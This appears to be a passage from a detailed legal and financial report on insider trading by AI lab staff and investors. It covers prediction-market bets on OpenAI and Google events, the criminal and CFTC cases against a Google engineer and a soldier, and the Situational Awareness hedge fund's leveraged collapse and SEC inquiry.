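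The legal scholars J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, call the SEC's theory a "harmful, unwarranted, and unfair expansion" of the rules. They argue that it will deter company insiders from trading anything in their own industry, even though they understand it best and their trades make prices more accurate. Losing those trades would do real harm if they come from general expertise, but the argument is a poor defence of Panuwat's trade, which at best moved Incyte's price towards its new level two trading days early.

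Kayla Kershen, another critic in the same article, objects that liability depends on what each employer happened to write. Two people could make the same trade on the same kind of secret, and only one would have broken federal law. This is true, but it follows from *O'Hagan*, under which the owner of a secret can let others use it. Congress could end the disparity by defining insider trading in a statute, as some scholars have urged.

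The Managed Funds Association (2025), another fund association and the US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief that supported neither side and raised a different concern, about investment funds. Funds often receive confidential information from companies that want to raise money, such as a biotech company's unpublished test results. If a loose "market connection" is enough to make that information material to other companies, a fund that looks at one biotech company's data might be afraid to trade shares in the rest of the sector. The groups asked the court to require proof that the information would have mattered to the other company's shareholders, and to let a written agreement override any implied duty.

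The request about materiality seems reasonable, and Panuwat would probably have lost under it anyway, because so many people had linked the two companies in writing. The request about written agreements would have helped him more, at least if the court read the policy as VanDyke does. Granting it would also give employers a good deal of power over who can be prosecuted. Freshfields notes that a company may decide not to forbid shadow trading, or may list exactly which trades it forbids. If a lab decided not to forbid shadow trading, and released its staff from their confidentiality promises for such trades, the SEC would have little to charge them with.

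## Bets by OpenAI and Google staff on prediction markets

An AI lab employee who knows when a product will launch can bet on the launch date itself through event contracts on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Panuwat, by contrast, had to guess how the sale of one drug company would move the shares of another. OpenAI has fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over bets on the company's search data.

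### A $40,000 bet on OpenAI's browser

In October 2025 a new Polymarket account bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch a web browser by the end of the month. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October, and the account made $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*.

Each "yes" contract paid $1 if the launch happened in time and nothing if it didn't. The account got back $47,000, so it must have held about 47,000 contracts, bought at an average of 85 cents. Traders read that price as an 85% chance of a launch. If most of them had thought the chance was 95%, they would have bought contracts at 85 cents and pushed the price up. The reading is approximate because traders also want compensation for fees, risk and tying up their money.

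A trader who puts the chance of the event at q can expect to make

number of contracts × (q − price).

An outsider who agreed with the market's 85% could expect no profit from a $40,000 bet, while an employee who had seen the launch plan and put the chance at 98% could expect to make about $6,000. By the employee's estimate, there was a 2% chance that the launch would slip into November and the bet would lose the whole $40,000.

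The account made 17.5% in at most three weeks. Someone who traded shares on the date of a major model release could expect about 1% over three days. The bettor also didn't have to worry about tariffs or company earnings, because the bet depended only on the launch.

However, few people trade these contracts, which limits how much an insider can make. Suppose sellers are offering 10,000 contracts at 80 cents, 20,000 at 85 cents and 17,000 at 88 cents. Someone who spends $40,000 buys all of them, and the next buyer has to pay more. At 95 cents, even a buyer who is certain of the outcome makes only about 5%.

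An insider also has to read a market's terms carefully. Accrue's *OpenAI browser by October 31* required a standalone program that the public could use in at least one country, so a browser extension or a private test would not have counted. An employee who knew that OpenAI planned an October launch for invited testers only should have bet on "no".

### The employee OpenAI dismissed

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about it earlier in the year. She wrote that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired described it as the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone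 over such trades.

OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the public doesn't know which contracts they bought, how much they staked or whether they made money. Nothing published connects the employee with the $40,000 browser bet.

The dismissal doesn't show that the employee committed a crime, either, because a company can fire someone for breaking its policies without proving everything a prosecutor would have to prove. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had brought two cases over Polymarket bets in 2026 by the end of May, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), and neither was about OpenAI.

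### What Unusual Whales found

Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists traders by wallet address rather than by name. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched these records for bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, using criteria including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The positions concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

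*The Information* described another group of suspicious bets in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The table lists them with the two most striking examples from Unusual Whales, along with what the press had already reported.

| Event | Suspicious bets | What outsiders could have read |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | Two days after the board removed Altman, a new wallet bet on a return; it made over $16,000 and never bet again | News that the board was discussing a return |
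| Launch of the Atlas browser, October 2025 | 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before the launch | A July report that OpenAI would release a browser within weeks |
| Release of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Four accounts made over $13,000 together | Reports that the release was days away |

The browser bets are the hardest to explain without inside information. The July report said the browser was weeks away but gave no date, and by October three months had passed. Someone relying on that report would have had no particular reason to bet in those 40 hours. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, argued that so many new wallets making the same bet at once raises the question of "whether the secret is getting out".

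But a flagged position does not prove insider trading. Many honest people open an account to bet on one event that interests them and never come back. As with searches for unusual option trading, a screen that covers enough bets will flag some innocent ones. The 60 wallets may also belong to fewer than 60 people. A group of 13 wallets can belong to one person trying to make a large bet less obvious, or to 13 friends acting on one tip. The screen would also tend to miss an insider who had used the same account for years and kept each bet small.

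The share of flagged bets that win can also be a misleading measure of a screen. Gizmodo reported that about 85% of the suspected insider trades publicised by Tre Upshaw, the creator of a similar tool, had won. A person with no inside information who bought contracts at 85 cents would also win about 85% of the time, and would make no money. The figure would be impressive if the flagged traders had paid 40 cents on average, but Gizmodo's article doesn't give the prices.

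Some people probably used leaked information from OpenAI to place bets, but the evidence doesn't support Saincome's stronger claim to Wired that the data showed insider betting was "happening all over the place". To show that a particular person bet on inside information, an investigator has to identify the wallet's owner and establish that the owner had access to the information. US prosecutors say they have done both in the case of a Google employee.

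### The case against Michele Spagnuolo

On 27 May 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a criminal complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian software engineer who worked for Google and lived in Switzerland. They allege that he made about $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of the most popular searches, before Google published it. The derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed a civil complaint the same day, as Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reported.

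According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo used an internal tool with a banner that included the words "Google Confidential" in red. He had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, an account called AlphaRaccoon risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's data. A profit of $1.2 million on that sum is a return of about 44%.

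*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Spagnuolo's bets allegedly followed internal figures. He first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person of the year. When the figures later showed the singer D4vd in the lead, Spagnuolo placed new bets, at a time when Polymarket's price implied that D4vd had almost no chance. If a contract costs one cent, $1,000 buys 100,000 of them, which pay $100,000 if the bet wins. But few people will sell that many at that price, which is one reason to bet on related questions as well.

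Fortune (2026) reported that Spagnuolo also allegedly bet hundreds of thousands of dollars against famous people such as Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump taking first place. These bets could make money even if he did not know who would win. If traders give the pope a 40% chance, a "no" contract costs about 60 cents. Anyone who knows the pope is far behind can expect to make about 40 cents on each contract.

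Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. He did not enter a plea at his first hearing, and the court released him on a $2.25 million bond. Google put him on leave and called using its confidential information to bet "a serious breach of our policies".

The case matters to AI lab staff, even though it involved a ranking of search terms, because the prosecutors' theory would also cover a bet on an AI model. Under that theory, an employee who promises to keep an employer's information confidential and then secretly bets on it has committed misappropriation, even though no company's shares change hands. That information could be a launch calendar, or a test score, since Polymarket has offered contracts on which company will have the top model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard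 at the end of a month. Google said that the tool Spagnuolo used was open to all its employees, so an employee doesn't need special access to be charged.

On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which again draws on Wired, they argue in the motion that the bets were ordinary gambling, that US law doesn't cover them, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. They do not deny outright that he used Google's information. As far as is publicly known, the judge had not ruled by early December.

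In *Carpenter*, the case of the Wall Street Journal reporter, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a newspaper's confidential plans for its columns were its property, so taking them could be fraud. But a recent precedent supports the argument about commercial value. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former manager at the digital collectibles marketplace OpenSea, who had bought items before OpenSea featured them on its home page. The appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that the information could count as property even if it had no commercial value to OpenSea.

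Google will presumably say that an early look at its most popular annual list has some value. An employee of an AI lab would find it harder to argue that a launch date has none, because labs time their releases against each other and a rival that knew the date could bring its own launch forward.

### Rule 180.1 and the government's secrets

The CFTC issued Rule 180.1 in 2011 under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, and modelled it on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule bans fraud in connection with futures, commodities and swaps, and the CFTC reads it as covering misappropriation.

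The rule does not require traders to reveal everything they know. Derivatives markets developed around farmers and merchants who used them to protect themselves against price changes, and who knew more about their own business than anyone else did. A grain company that expects a poor harvest may buy futures without telling the seller why. A lab could likewise bet on its own launch date without misappropriating anything, but it would break the platforms' rules, and it could face accusations of manipulation because it controls the outcome.

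On 25 February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the advisory stated that the CFTC has full authority over misconduct on the exchanges it licenses, even when an exchange has already punished the trader. The advisory listed misappropriation first among the illegal practices that might be relevant. Courts don't have to accept the agency's reading of the law, but the advisory makes it harder for employees to claim that nobody had warned them. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* told companies that employees who bet on confidential company information can breach a duty they already owe their employer.

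The advisory discussed two cases that Kalshi had handled itself. In one, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with what Kalshi called "near-perfect" success. Kalshi suspended the editor for two years and fined him $20,000, and his employer later fired him, according to Fortune (2026). The other case involved a former candidate for governor of California.

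A separate rule bars federal employees from using confidential information from their work to trade futures, options or swaps for personal gain. Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule, after the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which the villains try to trade orange juice futures on a stolen government crop report. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, the CFTC first used the rule against Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier.

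Van Dyke allegedly helped plan the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he bet about $34,000 on Polymarket contracts, including "Maduro out by January 31", and made more than $400,000. These figures imply an average price of about 8 cents, so other traders thought Maduro was very unlikely to fall. The Justice Department charged him with misusing and stealing government information, commodities fraud, wire fraud and making an unlawful monetary transaction. He pleaded not guilty.

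The government rule could apply to a federal employee who tests an unreleased model and bets on its launch, but it would not normally apply to the lab's own staff, whose secrets belong to a private company. The CFTC would have to rely on Rule 180.1 for them.

### Swaps or gambling

Both rules cover event contracts only if the contracts are financial instruments that the Commodity Exchange Act regulates. The government says they are swaps, which the act defines to include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Almost any event has some economic consequence, so the definition could cover nearly every bet. Spagnuolo's lawyers say it would make a charity raffle or a local table tennis match a financial instrument.

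Van Dyke's lawyers make a similar argument. At a hearing on 7 October, one of them told Judge Margaret Garnett that the bets were "gambling, not hedging", and that a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome (Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Garnett seemed doubtful and asked about Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said that the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of secret information, and that "the swap is just part of it".

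The CFTC had argued in its own lawsuit that Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices (DeFi Rate, *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*). Prosecutors wrote in a filing that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova (2026), *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). They argued that the contracts would count as swaps even under the test of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that has considered the question. Van Dyke was due to stand trial on 7 December with the swap question still unresolved (Tupikova (2026), *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

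Most rulings on the question come from a different dispute, in which several states want to apply their gambling laws to prediction markets and the companies reply that only the CFTC may regulate swaps. The Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits have disagreed about whether sports contracts are swaps and how far federal law displaces state law (Giovanetto, *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge*). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against the prediction markets in August 2026. In November a federal judge in Manhattan held that sports contracts from the company Novig were not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026). On 4 December a judge in Utah refused the federal government's request to stop that state from enforcing its gambling laws (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ's 'absurd' gamble to rescue billion-dollar firm craps out*, 2026).

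The Novig ruling doesn't bind the judges in the Spagnuolo and Van Dyke cases, even though all three cases are in the same court. Sports contracts are also easier to distinguish from finance than most contracts about AI. When OpenAI launched its browser, which competes with Google's Chrome, Alphabet's shares closed more than 2% lower. That is a financial consequence on almost any reading of the definition. The name of the most-searched singer is a much weaker example, so a court could reject the commodities charge against Spagnuolo but accept one over bets on a model release.

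Insiders could still be convicted of wire fraud if courts decide that these contracts are not swaps. Wire fraud covers schemes to take someone's property by deception, whatever the trader bought. Prosecutors would have to show that the secret was the employer's property, so the argument about commercial value would matter here. Van Dyke's lawyers also want the wire fraud charge dismissed. They argue that the bets defrauded nobody, and one of them asked who Van Dyke was supposed to pay restitution to.

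The Trump administration supports the prediction market companies against the states, and the president's eldest son advises both Polymarket and Kalshi, as PBS noted. The CFTC told the Ninth Circuit in February that it alone has jurisdiction over prediction markets (A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026)). If the CFTC loses that argument, it may also lose its power to punish insiders who trade the same contracts. Todd Phillips, a financial regulation expert, told Wired that Spagnuolo was "basically making the same argument as the states" and said he expected the issue to reach the Supreme Court.

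### Bets on a foreign platform

Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but Americans are not supposed to use its main site. The CFTC shut the company out of the US market in 2022 because it had sold event contracts without approval. The company began returning to the US in 2025 with a separate, regulated exchange. An entity that says it is based in Panama runs the main site, where Spagnuolo allegedly placed his bets from Zurich.

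Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign site. The Commodity Exchange Act's rules on swaps apply abroad only to activity with a direct and significant connection to US commerce. In 2019 the appeals court in New York rejected a lawsuit over trading in North Sea oil because the conduct was mostly foreign. Prosecutors can point out that the information came from a Californian company and that Polymarket's managers are in New York. But the alleged trade itself took place elsewhere, so the argument seems to be one of Spagnuolo's better ones. Lawyers at Akin, in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, expect the case to help clarify how far the act extends.

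It would be much less useful to an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco. The engineer might reach the main site through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, but would still have placed the bet from the United States, using information stolen from an American employer. A researcher in a lab's London or Zurich office would have a better chance of avoiding US charges, but would be no more likely to keep the job. Other countries may also bring charges. In early 2026, Israel indicted two people for allegedly using secret military information to bet on prediction markets.

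### The platforms' rules and a bill in Congress

Polymarket used to welcome informed traders. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that the site was "cool" because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. He also told *60 Minutes* that it was good for people to have an edge.

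Polymarket has since changed its position, and by May 2026 it had rewritten its rules to forbid users from trading on contracts where they might have confidential information or could influence the outcome. It also says it helped the authorities with the Spagnuolo investigation. Its rules could matter in court. At Van Dyke's hearing, Garnett pointed out that everyone who uses the site has to agree not to bet on inside information.

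Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, also bans insider trading. Its staff search social media, employment records and other public information for connections between bettors and events (ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026)). The company said it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. For elections, it checks users' names against lists of paid campaign staff. No comparable public list of AI lab employees exists, though many researchers put their employer on LinkedIn.

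Anyone can see a suspicious bet on Polymarket's main site, but finding out who made it may take a subpoena. In AlphaRaccoon's case, the FBI traced cryptocurrency payments. Kalshi, by contrast, knows its customers' names, but outsiders can't follow a customer from one bet to the next, so a firm like Unusual Whales could not do the same analysis there. A lab that wants to know whether its staff are betting would learn more from Kalshi's records, if it could get them.

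In January 2026, after reports of the Maduro bet, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to stop federal officials from betting on government policy. By late that month it had 30 co-sponsors, all Democrats. The bill is aimed at people like Van Dyke and would do little about an engineer at a private lab. Whether Rule 180.1 applies to that engineer would still depend on how the courts define a swap.

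### Whether insider betting makes the odds better

Upshaw, who made the tool for spotting suspicious bets, told Bloomberg that insider trading "just accelerates the truth". This argument has some merit. If an OpenAI employee's buying raises the price of a contract on the browser from 60 to 85 cents, everyone who looks at the price gets a better estimate. A prediction market that excludes people who know the answer will be less accurate than one that includes them, at least for a while.

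People who trade with insiders bear the cost. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, and one order in five comes from an insider who knows the answer. The other traders buy "yes" or "no" at random. If the launch is going to happen, 60% of all orders will be for "yes" (the insiders' 20% plus half of the remaining 80%), compared with 40% if it isn't. A dealer who receives an order for "yes" should therefore raise the estimate from 50% to 60%, and has to charge 60 cents to avoid losing money on average. A trader without inside information pays 60 cents for a contract that is worth 50 cents to them. If only one order in fifty came from an insider, the dealer could charge 51 cents.

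The same 10 cents measure both the improvement in the odds and the extra cost to everyone else. If that cost gets too high, ordinary traders leave, insiders have nobody to trade with, and the market stops producing useful odds. This is presumably part of why Polymarket and Kalshi now want to keep insiders out.

The benefit also depends on what people can do with the information. Hirshleifer's point about private forecasts applies here because most people gain nothing from learning on a Sunday that a browser will come out on Tuesday. The 13 new wallets placed their bets in the 40 hours before the launch, so their information reached the public less than two days early, and the people who took the other side of the bets lost money.

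A rival company that sees a sudden run of bets on a launch can prepare a response or announce something first. It doesn't have to watch the market itself. Upshaw's tool posted the $40,000 browser bet on X as a possible insider trade, and some followers copied the bet. If the bettor was an employee, they had in effect told everyone who followed the account that the launch was probably close.

Betting can also change what the lab does. Suppose a product manager buys $40,000 of "no" contracts at 15 cents, expecting a launch to miss its deadline. If the launch is late, the contracts pay about $267,000. This gives the manager a strong reason to delay the launch, for example by finding one more bug. A deadline is easy to miss by a day or two, and colleagues would struggle to prove the delay was deliberate.

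The accuracy argument is stronger when a lab is hiding information the public needs. If a lab had discovered that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and had told nobody, a jump in the price of a related contract might be the first warning. But people could not tell from the price what the model could do or how anyone knew. An employee who wanted to warn them could tell a regulator or a reporter, as Dirks's informants tried to do, and would not have to delay the warning to buy contracts first.

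## Situational Awareness: an AI investment fund with close ties to the labs

An employee who secretly bets on their employer's launch date is plainly using inside information. The line between expertise and inside information is harder to draw for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a professional investor who used to be a researcher at OpenAI, owns part of another lab and has friends at both. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 67% in July. The SEC has asked the fund's banks for information, but no report says that any authority has accused the fund or Aschenbrenner of insider trading.

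### From an essay to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Sharon Goldman's Fortune profile of him (2025), he says the "leak" was a safety planning document he showed to three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him over a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

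Two months later, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that AI could plausibly match human abilities by 2027, and that companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centers and power. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the labs, understood what was coming. A note at the end lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field "or SF-gossip"; of these, only gossip could get an investor into trouble.

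The fund's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund took its first outside money on 1 November 2024, according to *situational awareness lp* (2026), a blog post that traces the fund through its regulatory filings. The fund's strategy followed the essay. At the end of 2024 it reported six US holdings, including the chip designer Marvell and three power producers. It later bought data center companies and memory makers, and shorted software companies that it expected AI to displace.

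| Date | Reported size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $0.25 billion | US-listed shares and options |
| End of 2025 | $5.5 billion | US-listed shares and options |
| March 2026 filing | $9.3 billion | All assets, including any bought with borrowed money |
| Early July 2026 | Over $30 billion or $45 billion | Investors' capital; newspapers disagree |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion or $15 billion | Investors' capital; newspapers disagree |

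The quarterly filings behind the first two rows omit short sales, private stakes and many foreign shares. They also list options at the full value of the shares they cover. In early 2025 the fund reported $459.6 million of Intel call options covering about 20.2 million shares. That works out to $22.71 a share, which was Intel's share price. The fund would have paid much less for the options themselves.

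The New York Times put the fund's peak at more than $30 billion, while CNBC and the Wall Street Journal put it at $45 billion, according to The Next Web's *The SEC has subpoenaed four banks over Situational Awareness*. A 67% loss would leave about $10 billion of the lower figure or $15 billion of the higher one, and newspapers have reported both amounts. Some reports give a fall from $45 billion to $10 billion, which is a 78% drop and is consistent with a 67% loss only if investors also withdrew money or the figures measure different things.

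### The collapse of July 2026

By July the fund had borrowed about $3 for every $1 of its own capital. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own capital, borrows $300, and invests the full $400 in shares. If the shares fall 10%, it loses $40, leaving it with $60 of capital and $360 of shares. The shares are now worth six times its capital, up from four times, even though it hasn't bought any more. Its lenders will demand more collateral (a margin call), and the fund may have to sell shares while prices are falling.

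Situational Awareness was also losing on its short positions. In mid-July, cheap open models from China unsettled investors in AI, and chip and data center shares fell while software shares rose. The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, puts the fund's stakes in two memory makers at the end of June at $5.7 billion for SanDisk and $5.6 billion for Micron. In July, SanDisk fell 47% and Micron 29%.

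Early on 30 July, the investment firm Citadel agreed to buy most of the fund's public portfolio at roughly 10% below market prices. Sen and Saini (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Aschenbrenner told investors "We let you down this month". The fund was down 67% for July but still up 80% for the year. According to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), an earlier letter gave a return of 439% through June. The figures are consistent, since $100 would have grown to $539 by the end of June and then shrunk to about $178 in July.

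Reports also differed on whether the fund sold any of its stake in Anthropic, but it probably didn't. The fund offered some of the stake to a few existing Anthropic shareholders at a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline. A group led by the investment firm Greenoaks expected to close the purchase the next morning, and Anthropic, which had to approve any transfer, had agreed. Aschenbrenner then withdrew the offer because he had the Citadel deal. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal* also reports that the talks ended without a transaction. In November the fund still held Anthropic shares worth an estimated $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

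The fund paid off its lenders and began trading public shares again in September. By the end of that month it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company whose shares fell 58% in October (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*). It is not publicly known whether the fund still owned the shares when they fell. In November Aschenbrenner was discussing new borrowing and a new fundraising round. The fund had grown from eight employees to about 30 and was looking for a chief risk officer.

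Anthropic applied in October to list its shares on Nasdaq and had gone public by late November. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was then about 70% invested in public companies and 30% in private ones. Anthropic presumably makes up much of the public portion. The fund was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, before AI shares fell in October.

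### What the SEC has asked

In August 2026 newspapers reported that the SEC had subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America to find out when the fund had traded and what it had told its lenders about its borrowing. The banks and the SEC declined to comment. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) points out that an inquiry doesn't mean that a firm is the focus of an investigation, and that it can end without any action. The fund said that it expected regulators to look closely at any fund with such large gains or losses, and that it would cooperate. No accusation had become public by early December.

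Investigators in an insider trading case would ask about the timing of trades, but so would investigators examining how the banks had handled the margin calls or whether other people had traded on the fund's troubles.

Private knowledge of those troubles was also valuable, because a trader could have used it to short the fund's largest holdings before the fund sold them. The fund told its investors about heavy losses on 24 July, according to the newsletter writer Tae Kim, who cites the Financial Times. Five days later, someone acting for the fund called David Mann, who manages a family's investments, and offered him Anthropic shares if he could buy them overnight. Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner was "being forced to sell".

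A bank employee who did so after seeing the margin calls would be betraying a client, but a rival who worked it out from the fund's public filings and falling share prices would be doing ordinary research. The Next Web reported that rival traders studied the fund's holdings and learned from banks' general reports on their clients that borrowing in technology shares was falling.

### Combining public and private facts

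In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a skilled analyst's mosaic of public facts and minor private ones may reveal something material. The analyst may still trade on that mosaic, but may not trade on a single confidential fact that is material by itself if it came through a breach of duty or under a promise of confidentiality.

Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changes the "total mix" of available information. Suppose a fund studies a lab's leases and job advertisements and estimates a 30% chance that the lab will rent computers from a particular cloud company, and that the contract would add 25% to the cloud company's value. The chance of getting the contract is then worth 7.5% of the company's value.

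At a party, an engineer from the lab complains that its computers are always overloaded. The complaint is a harmless piece of a mosaic, and the fund raises its estimate to 32%, which adds half a percentage point to the value. If the engineer had instead said that the lab would sign the contract on Thursday, that would have been a material secret, and the fund might have raised its estimate to 95%, adding more than 16 points.

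A fund that hears the date may also have to cancel a purchase it was about to make on its own research. The SEC's rule treats a trade as based on secret information if the fund was aware of that information when it traded, unless it had already committed to the trade, for example in a written plan. Careful investors therefore sometimes ask people not to share such information with them.

Investors accused of insider trading often say that they were only building a mosaic. Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon, argued this at his trial in 2011. Galleon did a lot of research, but the jury also heard recorded phone calls in which insiders gave him confidential company news, and it convicted him on all 14 counts. Trading on a tip is still illegal if the investor has also done good research, though the research can make the tip harder to detect.

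### What a former employee still knows

Confidentiality duties usually continue after someone leaves a lab, so former employees still may not trade on its secrets. But most of those secrets lose their value to a trader over time. A launch date is worthless after the launch, and a test score loses most of its value once the public can try the model. A five-year plan to build data centers stays valuable for longer. Researchers can also take their general skill with them, such as judging whether a new training method is likely to work.

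Aschenbrenner left OpenAI more than six months before his fund took its first outside money. In between, OpenAI released GPT-4o and a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, so outsiders could test much of what its staff had been working on in spring 2024. Secrets from April 2024 can hardly explain a gain of 439% in the first half of 2026. Knowing how to read a technical paper and which trends lab researchers take seriously might explain part of it, but that knowledge is expertise rather than inside information.

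For example, the investor Graham Duncan, who also advises the fund, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, had been following DeepSeek before R1 caused the crash of January 2025, thought investors were overreacting, and bought shares while others sold. The fund's filings are consistent with this account. Between the end of December and the end of March, the fund nearly doubled its holding in Constellation Energy, which fell 20% on the day of the crash. The filings don't show when in that period it bought, and Duncan is not a neutral witness, but all the information needed for this trade was public.

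### What a lab tells its investors

Large investors in a private company often receive regular accounts and forecasts that the public never sees, and these can be much more recent than anything a former employee remembers. Before Anthropic's public filing, for example, the press reported that the company had projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic also said that its annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May.

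An investor who saw monthly figures in March and April would have known early that Anthropic was likely to need many more computers. This might not be material to a company as large as Nvidia, but it could easily be material to a small cloud company that hoped to get much of its business from Anthropic. An investor who had promised to keep the figures confidential and secretly bought the cloud company's shares could be liable for misappropriation. Once a newspaper had published the figures, the investor could trade on them like anyone else. The public does not know what information Anthropic gave Situational Awareness.

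Some investors hear from more than one lab. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) names Sequoia and Altimeter as OpenAI investors that were expected to invest in Anthropic too, and poweredbyai.app's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* counts at least a dozen such firms. An investor who sees both labs' accounts may notice that one is taking customers from the other before either lab does. Investing in both is legal, but the labs have a reason to restrict what they tell these investors. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI tells investors they will lose access to its confidential information if they make more than a passive investment in a competitor.

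Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish its results every quarter, and an SEC rule called Regulation FD generally stops it from giving material news to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. But someone who does learn a secret about Anthropic can now trade its shares within seconds, rather than having to guess which supplier or competitor will be affected.

### Friends and family

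Aschenbrenner once shared a home with Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas and has hosted happy hours for staff of both labs. In August 2026 he married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their overlapping circles. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and The Next Web notes that no source suggests the marriage involved any offence. Many people in San Francisco who invest in AI have friends or relatives at a lab.

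The rules on tipping apply when a friend deliberately passes on a secret, but they may not apply when someone overhears one. In the early 1980s Barry Switzer, a football coach at the University of Oklahoma, was sunbathing at a track meet when he overheard a company director telling his wife about a possible sale of the business. Switzer bought shares and made money. A federal judge found in 1984 that he was not liable, because the director had not meant to tell him anything and gained nothing from it.

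A spouse would have much more trouble with that defence. Under Rule 10b5-2, a person who learns a secret from a spouse, parent, child or sibling owes a duty of trust unless they can show the relative had no reason to expect confidentiality. In 2024 Tyler Loudon pleaded guilty to securities fraud. He and his wife, a manager at the oil company BP, were both working from home when he overheard her discussing BP's plan to buy a chain of truck stops. He made about $1.7 million on the chain's shares. Prosecutors did not accuse his wife of anything, but BP fired her.

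An investor whose spouse works at a lab can reduce the risk by telling both employers and handing decisions about the lab's shares to a colleague. This is harder if the investor founded the fund and the lab is one of its largest holdings. The investor would also have to think about the lab's suppliers and competitors, since the same news could affect them.

### Information barriers

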